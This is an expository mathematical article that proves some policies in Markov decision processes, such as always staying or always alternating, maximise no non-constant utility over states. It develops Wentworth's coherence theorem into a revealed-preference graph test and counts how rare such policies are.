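# Why a policy in a Markov decision process need not maximise any non-constant utility over states

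## Policies, states and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent maximises a utility function if nothing else it could do would give a higher average utility. Utility functions come from economics and decision theory, and people now apply them to almost anything that acts, including shoppers, firms, animals and computer programs.

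People often say that every agent has a utility function. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, phrases the first premise of an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah as "Any behavior whatsoever maximizes some utility function". AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this premise with a creature that just twitches, which perfectly maximises a utility function that ranks exactly that sequence of twitches highest. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a blog post about Shah's argument, concludes that he is broadly right but that the issue is more complicated than he allows.

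The remark does not specify what the utility function may depend on or whether it may be constant. If the utility may depend on the agent's actions, the remark is true. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024) states that every policy is optimal for some reward on pairs of state and action. The remark is also true if the utility may be constant, because every policy maximises a constant function. But if the utility may depend only on states of the world, and must give at least two of them different values, the remark is false, because some quite simple policies maximise no such function.

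### Environments and policies

To make this exact, we need a model of actions and their consequences. The usual one is the Markov decision process, and a small example shows all its parts.

Suppose a traveller is always in one of three *states*: at home, on the train or at the seaside. At each time step, the traveller takes one *action*. At home or at the seaside, the traveller can stay or board the train. On the train, the traveller can ride to the seaside or ride home. A *transition* is the passage from one state to the next, and the model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. In this example, boarding at home always leads to the train. If one train in ten were cancelled, boarding would lead to the train with probability 0.9 and leave the traveller at home with probability 0.1.

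Only the present state and the action affect what comes next. This is the Markov property, which gives the model its name. For example, how the traveller came to be on the train makes no difference to where it goes.

A full Markov decision process also includes a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *environment* for the states, actions and transition probabilities without the reward, which leaves out any indication of what is good or bad.

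A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The traveller's travel policy is "board at home, ride on to the sea, stay there", and the homebody policy is "stay at home, and head back there from anywhere else". With two actions in each of three states, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. Xu, Ngo and Soto ran their experiments on environments with ten states and four actions, which allow 4¹⁰ policies, a little over a million. A policy covers even states the agent may never enter, so the homebody policy includes an instruction for the seaside.

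Both of these policies are deterministic, meaning that they assign one action to each state, and they don't change over time. For many purposes this restriction doesn't matter. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recall the standard result that when an agent maximises the sum of its discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, some deterministic policy always achieves the maximum, so the agent can't gain by randomising.

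### Two ways for a utility over states to score a policy

A *utility over states* is a function *u* that assigns one number to each state and depends on nothing else, neither the action nor the route by which the agent arrived. Suppose the traveller's is

u(home) = 3, u(train) = 0, u(seaside) = 4.

The policy specifies what the traveller does in each place, and the utility function specifies how good each place is. Either can be defined without the other. An objective connects them by turning the utilities of single states into a score for a whole course of action, and there are two natural objectives.

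The *final-state* objective counts only the state that the agent occupies at a fixed last moment *T*:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,u(S_T)\,\right]$$

where $S_T$ is the state at time *T* and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over whatever chance the environment contains. It suits cases where only the outcome matters and the way there is neither pleasant nor costly.

The *per-step* objective adds up the utility of every state the agent visits:

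$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,u(S_t)\,\right]$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of utility with each step of delay. It also keeps the sum over infinitely many steps finite.

The two can disagree about the same policies and the same utilities. Start the traveller at home, let three steps pass, and set γ to 0.5:

| Step | Weight | Homebody policy | Travel policy |
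|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | home, 3 | home, 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | home, 3 | train, 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | home, 3 | seaside, 4 |
| 3 | 0.125 | home, 3 | seaside, 4 |
| Final-state score | | 3 | 4 |
| Per-step score | | 5.625 | 4.5 |

The trip is worth making under the final-state objective but not under the per-step objective, because the dull hour on the train comes early, when the weights are large. If the sum runs for ever, staying at home still wins, by 6 to 5. For a general γ, staying at home earns 3/(1 − γ) and travelling earns 3 + 4γ²/(1 − γ), so a more patient traveller would go, provided γ is greater than 3/4. At γ = 0.9, the homebody policy scores 30 and the travel policy scores 35.4.

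*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) instead ranks policies by their average utility per step over an endless run. A finite delay has no effect on this average, and the travel policy beats the homebody policy by 4 to 3.

### Utility and value

The *value* of a state is the total utility to be expected from that state onward under a given policy. For the per-step objective it satisfies a simple equation. The value of where the agent is now equals the utility of being there plus the discounted value of where the policy leads next:

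$$V^{\pi}(s) = u(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

In this equation, π is the policy, π(s) is the action it gives in state *s*, and *P* is the transition probability. For the travel policy at γ = 0.9, we can work backwards from the sea. Staying there for ever has value 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, the train has value 0 + 0.9 × 40 = 36, and home has value 3 + 0.9 × 36 = 35.4.

So the train has the lowest utility of the three states but a higher value than home, because it is a means to an end. Unlike utility, value also depends on the policy. Under the homebody policy, home has value 30 and the train only 27, because the train then just leads back home after a delay.

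The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) give chess as a clear example. For a player who cares only about the result, each position where the player has won has utility 1, each position where the player has lost has utility −1, and every other position has utility 0. A position with an extra queen therefore has utility 0, but it has a high value for a player who can convert it into a win.

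It's easy to confuse a state's utility with its value as a stepping stone to other states, and Marklund and colleagues built a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. The states have utilities 0, −1 and some large number *M*, and the actions are move and stay. The agent must pass through the second state to reach the third, and it then returns to the first, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can leave again. The best policy always moves and incurs the −1 on every round trip. Suppose a designer includes some of the middle state's value as a stepping stone in its utility, and writes down *M*/20 instead of −1. If *M* is large and the wait is long enough, the policy that scores best on the designer's numbers stays in the middle state for ever. Its true utility is −1 per step, the lowest average possible in that environment. Van Roy describes the same thing in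 the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers trained a policy on a reward function fitted to people's choices between clips of play, and the policy stalled at the top of the ladder.

This matters for anyone who wants to recover a utility from behaviour. If an agent is maximising at all, its choice of one state over another reveals how the values of those states compare. The fact that the traveller boards the train, for example, doesn't mean that trains are good.

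### What it takes to rationalise a policy

A utility *rationalises* a policy if no other policy does better by that utility from any state. For the per-step objective, this means that $V^{\pi}(s) \geq V^{\pi'}(s)$ for every state *s* and every other policy π′. Other policies may do equally well.

The traveller's utility of 3, 0 and 4 rationalises the travel policy at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.5, where the homebody policy earns more from home. However, a utility of 1 at the seaside and 0 in the other two states makes the travel policy optimal at every discount factor, because no other policy gets to the sea sooner or spends more time there. One example is enough to show that a policy has a rationalising utility, but showing that it has none requires an argument that rules out infinitely many candidates at once.

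One candidate always succeeds. Suppose *u* gives every state the same number *c*. Then, whatever the policy,

- the final-state score is *c*;
- the per-step score is c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

Every policy maximises a constant utility function, because all policies score the same under it. Cao and colleagues discuss this case in relation to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. They call it pathological because all actions are optimal under a constant reward, so even a perfect record of the agent's behaviour is compatible with its having no preferences. The size of the constant doesn't matter, since adding the same amount to every state's utility raises every policy's score equally. A constant utility is therefore equivalent to a utility of zero everywhere.

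If constant utilities counted, the claim that every agent maximises some utility function would be true but uninformative. The utility must therefore be *non-constant*, meaning that it gives at least two states different numbers. This is a weak requirement, since any difference between any two states satisfies it. Yet some policies maximise no such utility, and an environment with two states is enough to produce an example.

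### The question as a task

Even when an environment and a policy are fully specified, whether the policy maximises some non-constant utility over states can depend on a few choices that the question leaves open. Once those choices are made, the question has a definite answer.

Whether a policy maximises some utility over states depends most obviously on the objective. With the per-step objective, it also depends on whether the discount factor γ is given in advance or can be chosen along with the utility. Abel and colleagues treat it as given, as part of the environment. With the final-state objective, the number of steps left matters. Suppose a traveller at home assigns utility 3 to home, 0 to the train and 4 to the destination. With three steps left, the traveller should board. With one step left, boarding means ending on the train for 0 instead of staying home for 3. So one has to decide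 whether the policy must be best only at the outset or at every later step too.

A policy is easier to rationalise if it only has to be optimal from one starting state. The definition of "rationalise" above requires the policy to be optimal from every state, but Abel and colleagues judge a policy by its value at a single start state. They point out that, under this approach, no reward function can rank one policy above another if the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. For example, if the traveller starts at the seaside, four of the eight policies stay there. A utility function that ranks the seaside highest makes all four optimal from that start, including the ones with absurd instructions for what to do at home.

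The last choice, what counts as a state, is the easiest to overlook. Van Roy notes that the states of a Markov decision process are usually an abstraction. A real agent receives observations and has to build its state from them using an update rule, and someone judging the agent's conduct may have a different set of states in mind. Suppose a traveller shuttles forever between home and the sea by train. If the only states are home, train and sea, this behaviour isn't a policy, because the traveller would have to take different actions on the train depending on the direction of travel. If the outbound and inbound trains are separate states, it is an ordinary policy on four states, and a utility can rate the two trains differently. The states can be split further, by day of the week or number of trips taken, until each one contains the whole journey so far and a utility over states has become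 a utility over histories.

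## A two-state counterexample, and which policies can fail

Take an environment with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying leaves the agent where it is, and moving takes it to the other state, with no chance involved. This allows four deterministic policies:

- *always stay*: stay at A, stay at B;
- *always move*: move from A, move from B;
- *go to A*: stay at A, move from B;
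- *go to B*: move from A, stay at B.

The policy "go to A" maximises the utility u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0 under both objectives and at every discount factor. It reaches A within one step and stays there, so if at least one step remains, its final-state score is 1, the highest possible. Under the per-step objective, it scores 1 at every moment except possibly the first, and no policy can change the starting state. Similarly, "go to B" maximises the utility u(A) = 0, u(B) = 1.

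"Always stay" and "always move" are each optimal only if A and B have the same utility, so neither policy maximises a non-constant utility over states.

Both examples come from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. He used the always-stay policy in an environment with any number of states in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), and described the always-move policy in a comment on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*. He considered utilities over the final state, which is the easier case to prove.

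### The proof for the final state

Suppose the always-stay policy is optimal with *T* ≥ 1 steps remaining. Starting from A, it ends in A, although the agent could have ended in B by moving once, so u(A) ≥ u(B). Starting from B, it ends in B, although the agent could have ended in A, so u(B) ≥ u(A). Therefore u(A) = u(B).

Under "always move", the agent ends in the other state if *T* is odd and where it began if *T* is even. Either way, the two starting states lead to different final states, and the agent could have reached either final state from either start. For the policy to be optimal, each state must therefore be at least as good as the other, so again u(A) = u(B).

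Since *T* was arbitrary, the result here is the same whether the policy must be best only at the start or at every later step too. Wentworth's theorem extends the same reasoning to every deterministic environment.

### The proof for utilities collected at every step

"Always move" also fails under the per-step objective, because a utility over states can't express a liking for variety along the way.

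The proof needs one standard fact about discounted decision processes. As Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, states it, a deterministic policy is optimal exactly when its action in every state *s* is one that maximises

$$u(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{*}(s')$$

where *V*\* is the value of each state under optimal behaviour. (Batra writes a reward that may also depend on the action; for a utility over states the first term is just *u(s)*.) *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (2026) recalls the reason. If a policy is optimal, its value in each state is the optimal value, which equals the maximum of this expression over actions, so the policy's own action must reach that maximum. Conversely, if a policy picks a maximising action everywhere, its value satisfies the same equation as *V*\*, and only one function satisfies that equation when γ is below 1.

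For a utility over states, the term *u(s)* is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it doesn't affect which action is best. In a deterministic environment, a policy is therefore optimal if and only if, from every state, it goes to an available next state with the highest value.

Now apply the rule to "always move". At A the policy goes to B when it could have stayed, so V(B) ≥ V(A). At B it goes to A when it could have stayed, so V(A) ≥ V(B). Call the common value *v*. The equation for the value of a state then gives

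$$u(A) = V(A) - \gamma V(B) = (1-\gamma)v, \qquad u(B) = V(B) - \gamma V(A) = (1-\gamma)v.$$

So the utilities are equal. "Always stay" produces the same two inequalities in the opposite order, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Only the last step goes beyond the final-state argument, because equal values don't always imply equal utilities. In the traveller's environment, for example, the train had a low utility and a high value.

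In the post *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth says that a system which maximises no utility over end states could still maximise a discounted sum of utility at each time step. Some systems do, but these two policies also fail under the discounted sum if the utility at each step depends only on the state.

The same post distinguishes two ways of handling ties. In the first, an agent that is indifferent between two options must randomise, so an agent that never randomises is never indifferent. The inequalities above then become strict, and "always move" requires V(B) > V(A) > V(B). This is impossible, so no utility rationalises the policy, not even a constant one. In the second, which the definition of "rationalise" follows, an indifferent agent may choose either option.

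### The same result in numbers

Set u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0 and γ = 0.9. The four policies have these values:

| Policy | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 10 | 9 |
| Always stay | 10 | 0 |
| Always move | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Go to B | 1 | 0 |

Starting from A, an agent that always moves collects 1 at every second step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. Staying at A once before moving again would raise the total to 1 + 0.9 × 5.26 = 5.74. Staying twice would raise it to 6.16, and staying for ever would raise it to 10. The policy "go to A", which moves from B and stays at A, therefore does better than "always move" and is just as simple. "Always stay" is also optimal from A, but from B it collects 0, while "go to A" collects 9.

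With only two states, this table covers every non-constant utility for γ = 0.9. Adding a constant to both states' utilities, or multiplying both by a positive number, does not change the ranking of policies. Any utility with u(A) > u(B) is therefore equivalent to the one in the table, and any utility with u(B) > u(A) is equivalent to the one with A and B swapped. Neither "always stay" nor "always move" is optimal in either case.

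Alternation does badly because it averages two simpler policies. Starting from A, the discounted time that an always-moving agent spends in each state is a weighted average of the times from staying at A for ever and from going to B for good, with weights γ/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 + γ). Its value is the same weighted average of their values, which in the numbers above is 0.474 × 10 + 0.526 × 1 = 5.26. An average can't exceed the larger of two values, and it equals the larger only if the two are equal, which happens here only when u(A) = u(B). *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) makes a similar observation about a larger environment, where no reward function over states makes it uniquely optimal to alternate between two particular states.

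This averaging argument uses only the start at A, so under the per-step objective "always move" fails even if the policy has to be optimal from just one starting state. "Always stay" meets this weaker requirement, because an agent that starts at A and stays there maximises a utility that prefers A and never uses its instruction for B. Under the final-state objective both policies meet it, because from a single start each ends in a single known state, and a utility can rank that state highest. "Always move" with the per-step objective is therefore the counterexample that depends least on the definitions.

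### What the counterexample leaves alone

*Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (2013), a paper on planning, uses the same per-step objective and definition of optimality, so the set-up isn't unusual. The counterexample depends on restricting the reward to states. If the reward may also depend on the action, every policy is optimal for some reward, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) adds that for any deterministic policy, some reward makes it the only optimal one. For example, a reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying makes "always move" optimal.

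*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) repeats an earlier two-state example that is easy to confuse with this one. The example has four deterministic policies, and a designer wants exactly two of them to be optimal. No reward function achieves this, even one that depends on actions, because optimality is decided state by state. In the environment of A and B, for instance, if "always stay" and "always move" are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so "go to A" and "go to B" are optimal as well. That result concerns a set of policies, each of which is optimal under some non-constant reward function. The result here is stronger, since a single policy maximises no non-constant utility, but it holds for a narrower class of utilities, those that depend only on the state.

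### A policy that never enters some state always passes

Failures become rarer in larger environments, even though a policy there has more opportunities to contradict itself. This follows from a short lemma. The lemma and the counts derived from it have no citation and rest on the proofs given with them.

Suppose that a policy never enters some state *x*. This means that the policy's action never leads to *x*, whatever state the agent is in, including *x* itself. The agent may start at *x*, but it then leaves at once and doesn't come back. Let the utility be 0 at *x* and 1 everywhere else. This utility is non-constant, and it rationalises the policy:

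- From any state other than *x*, the agent collects 1 at every step. The total is 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can collect more.
- From *x*, the agent collects 0 at first, which it can't avoid, and 1 at every step afterwards. The total is γ/(1 − γ), again the maximum.
- Under the final-state objective, with at least one step to go, the agent ends somewhere other than *x* and scores 1, which is the maximum.

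The lemma holds for every discount factor and every number of remaining steps, whether or not the environment is deterministic. It applies to both of the traveller's policies, since the travel policy never enters home and the homebody policy never enters the seaside. For example, the homebody policy is optimal for a utility of 0 at the seaside and 1 at home and on the train, although the traveller's behaviour doesn't suggest this utility.

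In a deterministic environment, a policy sends each state to one next state. If there are finitely many states and the policy enters all of them, no two states can share a next state, because that would leave some state unentered. Such a policy rearranges the states, so it is called a *permutation policy*. "Always stay" is the permutation that leaves every state in place, and "always move" is the one that swaps A and B. Every other policy in a finite deterministic environment leaves some state unentered, so by the lemma it maximises some non-constant utility, and only permutation policies can fail to do so.

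The traveller has two of them among the eight policies. One stays at home but, if it is ever away, shuttles between the train and the sea. The other shuttles between home and the train but, if it is ever at the sea, stays there. Both fail. Under the first, the traveller stays at home when the train was available, rides to the sea when home was available, and boards at the sea when staying was available. So

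$$V(\text{home}) \geq V(\text{train}) \geq V(\text{seaside}) \geq V(\text{home}),$$

the three values are equal, and the three utilities must be equal too. The second policy yields the same circle in reverse.

Not every permutation policy fails. Suppose we remove the road from B to A, so that an agent at B can only stay. "Always stay" is still a permutation policy, but now u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0 rationalises it. At A, the agent stays in the state with higher utility, and at B it has no other option.

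### The environment is part of the verdict

The last example kept the policy the same and changed only the available actions. Whether a policy is rationalisable depends on which actions are available and what they do, as well as on which action the policy picks in each state. Suppose "stay" at B took the agent to A and "move" left it at B. Choosing "stay" in both states would then take the agent to A and keep it there, which maximises any utility that is higher at A than at B.

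Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove a general version of this. They fix any non-constant reward function over states and draw the environment's transition probabilities uniformly at random. With *n* states and *m* actions there are *mⁿ* deterministic policies, and each is the unique best policy in an equal share of the possible environments. With two states and two actions, each share is a quarter. Their proof uses the rewiring trick. In every state where two policies choose different actions, they swap the effects of those actions, which turns an environment where the first policy is best into one where the second is best.

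In almost all of these random environments, every action can lead to every state, so every policy eventually enters every state and the lemma does not apply. The counterexamples still hold with noise, though. Suppose that staying and moving each work nine times out of ten and otherwise have the opposite effect. At A, an always-moving agent chooses a 0.9 chance of B over a 0.1 chance of B, which is optimal only if V(B) ≥ V(A). At B, moving is optimal only if V(A) ≥ V(B), so the two states must have equal values and therefore equal utilities.

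### How many policies fail

The environment of A and B can be generalised to *n* states, where the agent can go from any state to any state, including the one it is in, in one step. With one action for each possible next state, there are *nⁿ* policies. Every permutation policy fails in this environment. Since the agent can always go to any state, an optimal policy must always go to a state with the highest value. A permutation policy goes to every state from somewhere, so if it is optimal, every state must have the highest value. All the values are then equal, and hence so are all the utilities.

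The same argument applies when utility depends only on the final state. After *T* steps, a permutation policy takes the *n* starting states to *n* different final states. Each of these could be reached from every starting state, so if the policy is optimal, they must all have the maximum utility. Wentworth's always-stay policy is the simplest example.

The policies that fail are therefore exactly the permutations, and there are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 of them:

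| States | Policies | Policies that fail | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| 4 | 256 | 24 | 9.4% |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,628,800 | about 0.036% |

The share keeps falling, by a factor that approaches *e* ≈ 2.72 for each additional state.

Counting policies by where they lead, half of those in the environment of A and B fail, and no finite deterministic environment that gives the agent a real choice has a larger share. Suppose the agent can choose between *k* different next states at some state *s*, and hold the rest of the policy fixed. A policy can fail only if it is a permutation, so it must send *s* to the one state that no other state is sent to. At most one of the *k* options does this, so at most 1/*k* of all policies can fail. Since *k* is at least 2, at least half of them pass.

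*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* uses ten-state environments with about a million policies each. If the destination of every action in an environment of that size were chosen at random, on average about 380 of the policies would be permutations (0.036%, as in the last row of the table), and only those could fail.

A policy therefore need not maximise any non-constant utility over states, but policies that fail to do so can be rare. In the ten-state environment of the table, choosing each instruction by rolling a ten-sided die produces a rationalisable policy more than 99.9% of the time.

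We can learn little about the dice from that success rate, because the lemma needs only one neglected state, and a random policy on ten states leaves three or four unentered on average. Many policies also maximise the utility that the lemma supplies. If the utility is 0 at *x* and 1 elsewhere, every policy that avoids *x* is optimal, and in the ten-state environment that is 9¹⁰ of the 10¹⁰ policies, or about 35%. Far fewer policies are uniquely optimal for some utility.

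An agent with cyclic preferences, the textbook case of irrational choice, can still maximise a non-constant utility. Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes an agent whose choices rank a cookie above a pizza, the pizza above a carrot and the carrot above the cookie. Wentworth points out that these choices force the three foods to have equal value but leave open the value of anything else. If there is also a fourth state, having nothing to eat, which the agent can enter at any time but never does, then the agent can swap one food for the next for ever and still maximise a utility that is 1 for having food and 0 for having none.

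## Testing a policy against utilities over the final state

If the agent can't reach every state in one step, a permutation policy may pass, so we need another way to tell which policies fail. For the final-state objective, a theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* leads to a test that works in any deterministic environment.

### Wentworth's theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns the final-state objective, with last moment *T*, in a deterministic environment. The policy may depend on time as well as state. Wentworth proves that some policies are optimal only for a constant utility over final states. He adds that these are exactly the policies with "inconsistent revealed preferences transitively between all final states", a phrase he explains in his proof.

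The proof begins at the end and works backwards. Let *V(s, t)* be the highest final utility that the agent can still reach from state *s* at time *t*. At the last moment this is just the utility of the state, and before that it is the best value among the states one step away:

$$V(s,T) = u(s), \qquad V(s,t) = \max_{s'} V(s',t+1)$$

where *s′* ranges over the states that the agent can enter next from *s*. Take the traveller who assigns 3 to home, 0 to the train and 4 to the seaside. One step before the end, home has value 3, because the best the traveller can do is stay, while the train and the seaside both have value 4. Two steps before the end home has value 4 as well, since boarding now leaves time to reach the sea. As with per-step utility, a policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to an available next state with the highest value.

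Now suppose the policy reverses a choice. A commenter on the post describes a building with a front door and a side door, each of which leads to prize room A and prize room B. If the policy goes to A from the front door, A must be worth at least as much as B at time t. If it goes to B from the side door, B must be worth at least as much as A at time t. So V(A, t) = V(B, t).

The rooms may not be the end of the journey, so the third step carries this equality forward to the last moment. Let *F(s, t)* be the state in which the agent ends if it is in *s* at time *t* and follows its policy from then on. An optimal policy actually obtains the value of the state it is in, so u(F(A, t)) = V(A, t), and the same holds for B. Therefore

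$$u(F(A,t)) = u(F(B,t)).$$

If the policy leads from room A to the garden and from room B to the street, the garden and the street must have the same utility, however many steps the agent takes to get there.

If one reversed choice forces u(X) = u(Y) and another forces u(Y) = u(Z), then u(X) = u(Z), even if the agent never chooses between X and Z. If such equalities connect all the final states, the policy can maximise only a constant utility.

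To prove the converse, Wentworth groups the final states that the chains force to have equal utility. For any two groups, the policy either reveals a preference for one over the other or never chooses between them. He then orders the groups so that each comes after every group the policy rejects in favour of it, and uses a group's position in this order as its utility.

### The theorem as a procedure

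We can apply the theorem without working out the values by drawing a graph of final states, called the revealed-preference graph. The graph and the proofs about it below don't come from the post, although the reasoning is close to Wentworth's.

1. List the possible final states, meaning every state that at least one available action leads into.
2. For every state *s* and every time *t* before *T*, follow the policy to its final state *F(s, t)*. Draw an arrow from there to every other final state that the agent could have reached from *s* in the time left.
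3. Check whether one can get from every final state to every other by following arrows.

A graph that passes the check in step 3 is *strongly connected*. The policy maximises some non-constant utility over the possible final states exactly when its graph is not strongly connected.

Step 1 rules out a trivial case. If no action leads into some state, the agent can't end there, so every policy would maximise a utility of 0 for that state and 1 for all the others, even though that utility isn't constant over all states. "Non-constant" therefore has to mean here that two *possible* final states have different utilities.

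Take the travel policy, which boards at home, rides on to the sea and stays there, and let three steps remain at the outset.

| Steps left | The traveller is | Ends | Could have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at home | on the train | at home, on the train |
| 1 | on the train | at the seaside | at the seaside, at home |
| 1 | at the seaside | at the seaside | at the seaside, on the train |
| 2 or 3 | anywhere | at the seaside | anywhere |

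This gives arrows from the train to home and from the seaside to both home and the train. No arrow leads to the seaside, so the graph isn't strongly connected and the policy passes. A utility of 2 for the seaside, 1 for the train and 0 for home rationalises it.

The traveller's original utility of 3, 0 and 4 fails the test because the arrow from the train to home means the train must be at least as good as home. That arrow comes from boarding with one step left. If the policy only has to be best at the start, with three steps left, we draw only the arrows for that point. There is then no arrow from the train to home, and the original utility passes.

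In larger environments, it is enough to compare, at each state and time, the final state the policy reaches with those it would reach if the agent took one different action and then returned to the policy. Any other reachable final state lies beyond one of the possible next states, so a chain of later arrows leads to it. An environment with ten states, four actions and three steps to go needs at most 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 arrows. One can check strong connection by picking any final state and seeing whether arrows lead from it to all the others and from all the others back to it.

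### Why the procedure works

A policy is optimal from every state and at every time if and only if the final state it reaches is always at least as good as every final state it could have reached. In the graph, this means that utility never rises along an arrow.

If the graph is strongly connected, a path of arrows leads from any final state *x* to any other final state *y*. Utility never rises along a path, so u(x) ≥ u(y). A path also leads from *y* back to *x*, so u(y) ≥ u(x). Therefore u(x) = u(y) for every pair of final states, which makes the utility constant.

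Now suppose the graph isn't strongly connected. Then there are final states *x* and *y* with no path from *x* to *y*. Let *C* be the set containing only *x* and every state reachable from *x*. Give the states in *C* utility 0 and all other final states utility 1. This utility isn't constant, because *x* has 0 and *y* has 1. Utility could rise only along an arrow from a state in *C* to a state outside it. No such arrow exists, because any state an arrow leads to from *C* is also reachable from *x* and so is in *C*. Utility therefore never rises along an arrow, and the policy is optimal.

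If a policy maximises some non-constant utility over final states, it also maximises one with only two levels. The lemma about unentered states is the case where *C* contains a single state *x*. If the policy never enters *x*, it never ends there, and no arrow starts at *x*. Wentworth's list of groups gives a utility with as many levels as the policy's choices permit, such as the levels 2, 1 and 0 for the travel policy.

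### Three choices in a circle

A policy can fail the test without ever reversing a choice. Consider three starting states and three final states, X, Y and Z, with one step to go:

- from the first start the agent can reach X or Y, and goes to X;
- from the second it can reach Y or Z, and goes to Y;
- from the third it can reach Z or X, and goes to Z.

The agent chooses between each pair of final states in only one place, so it cannot choose X over Y in one place and Y over X in another. But it chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Any utility u that it maximises must therefore satisfy u(X) ≥ u(Y) ≥ u(Z) ≥ u(X), which makes all three equal.

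The traveller who stays at home, but otherwise shuttles between the train and the sea, makes the same kind of circle.

As worded, Wentworth's theorem gives the wrong result for the circle. Wentworth defines an inconsistent revealed preference between A and B as the policy picking A from one state when B was available, and B from another state when A was available. The circle contains no such pair, so under this definition it forces no equalities between utilities. The theorem then implies that some non-constant utility rationalises the policy, which is false.

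Wentworth's proof already uses the definition needed to fix this gap. When he orders the groups, he asserts that the preferences between them can't form a cycle, "since any cycle would be another inconsistent preference". This is true only if "inconsistent" includes cycles of any length, which makes his condition the same as strong connection. The gap doesn't affect his claim that some policies fail, because his always-stay policy reverses every pair.

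A circle of arrows rules out every non-constant utility only if it includes every possible final state. The agent that swaps foods forever passes the test because no arrow leaves the state of having nothing to eat, so no circle can include that state.

### Where routes never meet

In some environments, every policy passes the test. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that the theorem is trivial if the agent always starts in the same state and the environment branches like a tree, so that only one route leads to each state. One can then describe anything the agent does as the best way to reach the state where it ends up. Wentworth replied that this was "technically correct".

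The graph gives a short proof. Let *z* be the final state that the policy reaches from the start. An arrow into *z* from another final state would require a state *s* from which the agent could have reached *z* but ends elsewhere. Only one route leads from the start to *z*, so *s* would lie on that route. But the policy follows this route to *z*, so it also ends in *z* from *s*. Therefore no arrow leads into *z*, and if there is a second possible final state, the graph isn't strongly connected. A policy can fail only where different routes lead to the same state, as in the building with two doors.

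### Policies that are nearly optimal

Wentworth says that the theorem extends easily from perfect maximisers to approximately optimal policies, so it can be relevant to real agents, which make mistakes. If a policy is within ε of optimal, a reversed choice between A and B means that their values differ by at most ε. He does not say whether ε limits the total loss or the loss at each step.

Take the total first. Suppose the final state that the policy reaches is never worse than the best one available by more than ε. Utility can then rise along an arrow, but by at most ε, and along a path of *k* arrows it can rise by as much as *k*ε. In the circle of three, set

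u(X) = 0, u(Y) = ε, u(Z) = 2ε.

Choosing X over Y and choosing Y over Z each lose ε of utility, while choosing Z over X is optimal. No choice loses more than ε, even though the best and worst outcomes differ by 2ε.

We should measure ε as a share of the range between the utilities of the best and worst final states, since multiplying any utility by a small number shrinks every mistake. In the full graph without the shortcut, let *d* be the largest number of arrows on a shortest path between two final states. The range is then at most *d*ε. We can reach this limit by choosing a final state that is *d* arrows away from some other one, and setting each state's utility to ε times the smallest number of arrows needed to get there from the chosen state. So if the graph is strongly connected, the smallest mistake we can allow for with a non-constant utility is 1/*d* of its range.

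- For "always stay", where every final state is one arrow from every other, *d* is 1 and the mistake is the whole range. No policy could do worse.
- For the circle of three, *d* is 2 and the mistake is half the range.
- For a circle of 1,001 outcomes, *d* is 1,000 and the mistake is a thousandth of the range.

All three policies fail the exact test, but the last comes very close to maximising a utility with a clear best and worst outcome. It is therefore worth checking how long a failing policy's cycles are before concluding that it has no preferences over outcomes.

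If ε instead limits the loss at each step, the losses also add up. With ten steps left, the policy may finish as much as 10ε below the best available outcome, so arrows from early choices constrain the utility less than arrows from late ones.

### An agent that does not know which state it is in

In a Markov decision process, the agent observes the whole state at every step. Wentworth says that uncertainty about the present state "completely destroys the proof". The problem is the definition of *V(s, t)*, which takes the best action for each state separately. An agent that can't tell two states apart has to act the same way in both, so it may have to do worse in one to do well in the other.

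Two rooms look the same inside. In the first, the left door leads to X and the right door to Y. In the second, the destinations are swapped. An agent that always takes the left door ends in X from the first room and in Y from the second, although it could have reached either state each time. The graph has arrows from X to Y and from Y to X, so if these are the only final states, the policy maximises only constant utilities.

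But suppose the agent likes X, with u(X) = 1 and u(Y) = 0, and thinks it has a 90% chance of being in the first room. The left door gives it an expected utility of 0.9 and the right door 0.1, so going left is its best choice given its beliefs. An agent that prefers Y and thinks the second room more likely would also go left. To recover a utility from such behaviour, we must also recover the agent's beliefs, and Wentworth says he would ideally like a theorem that derives both. He also notes that such an agent could use the state to store information, for example by chalking a mark on the wall to recognise the room later.

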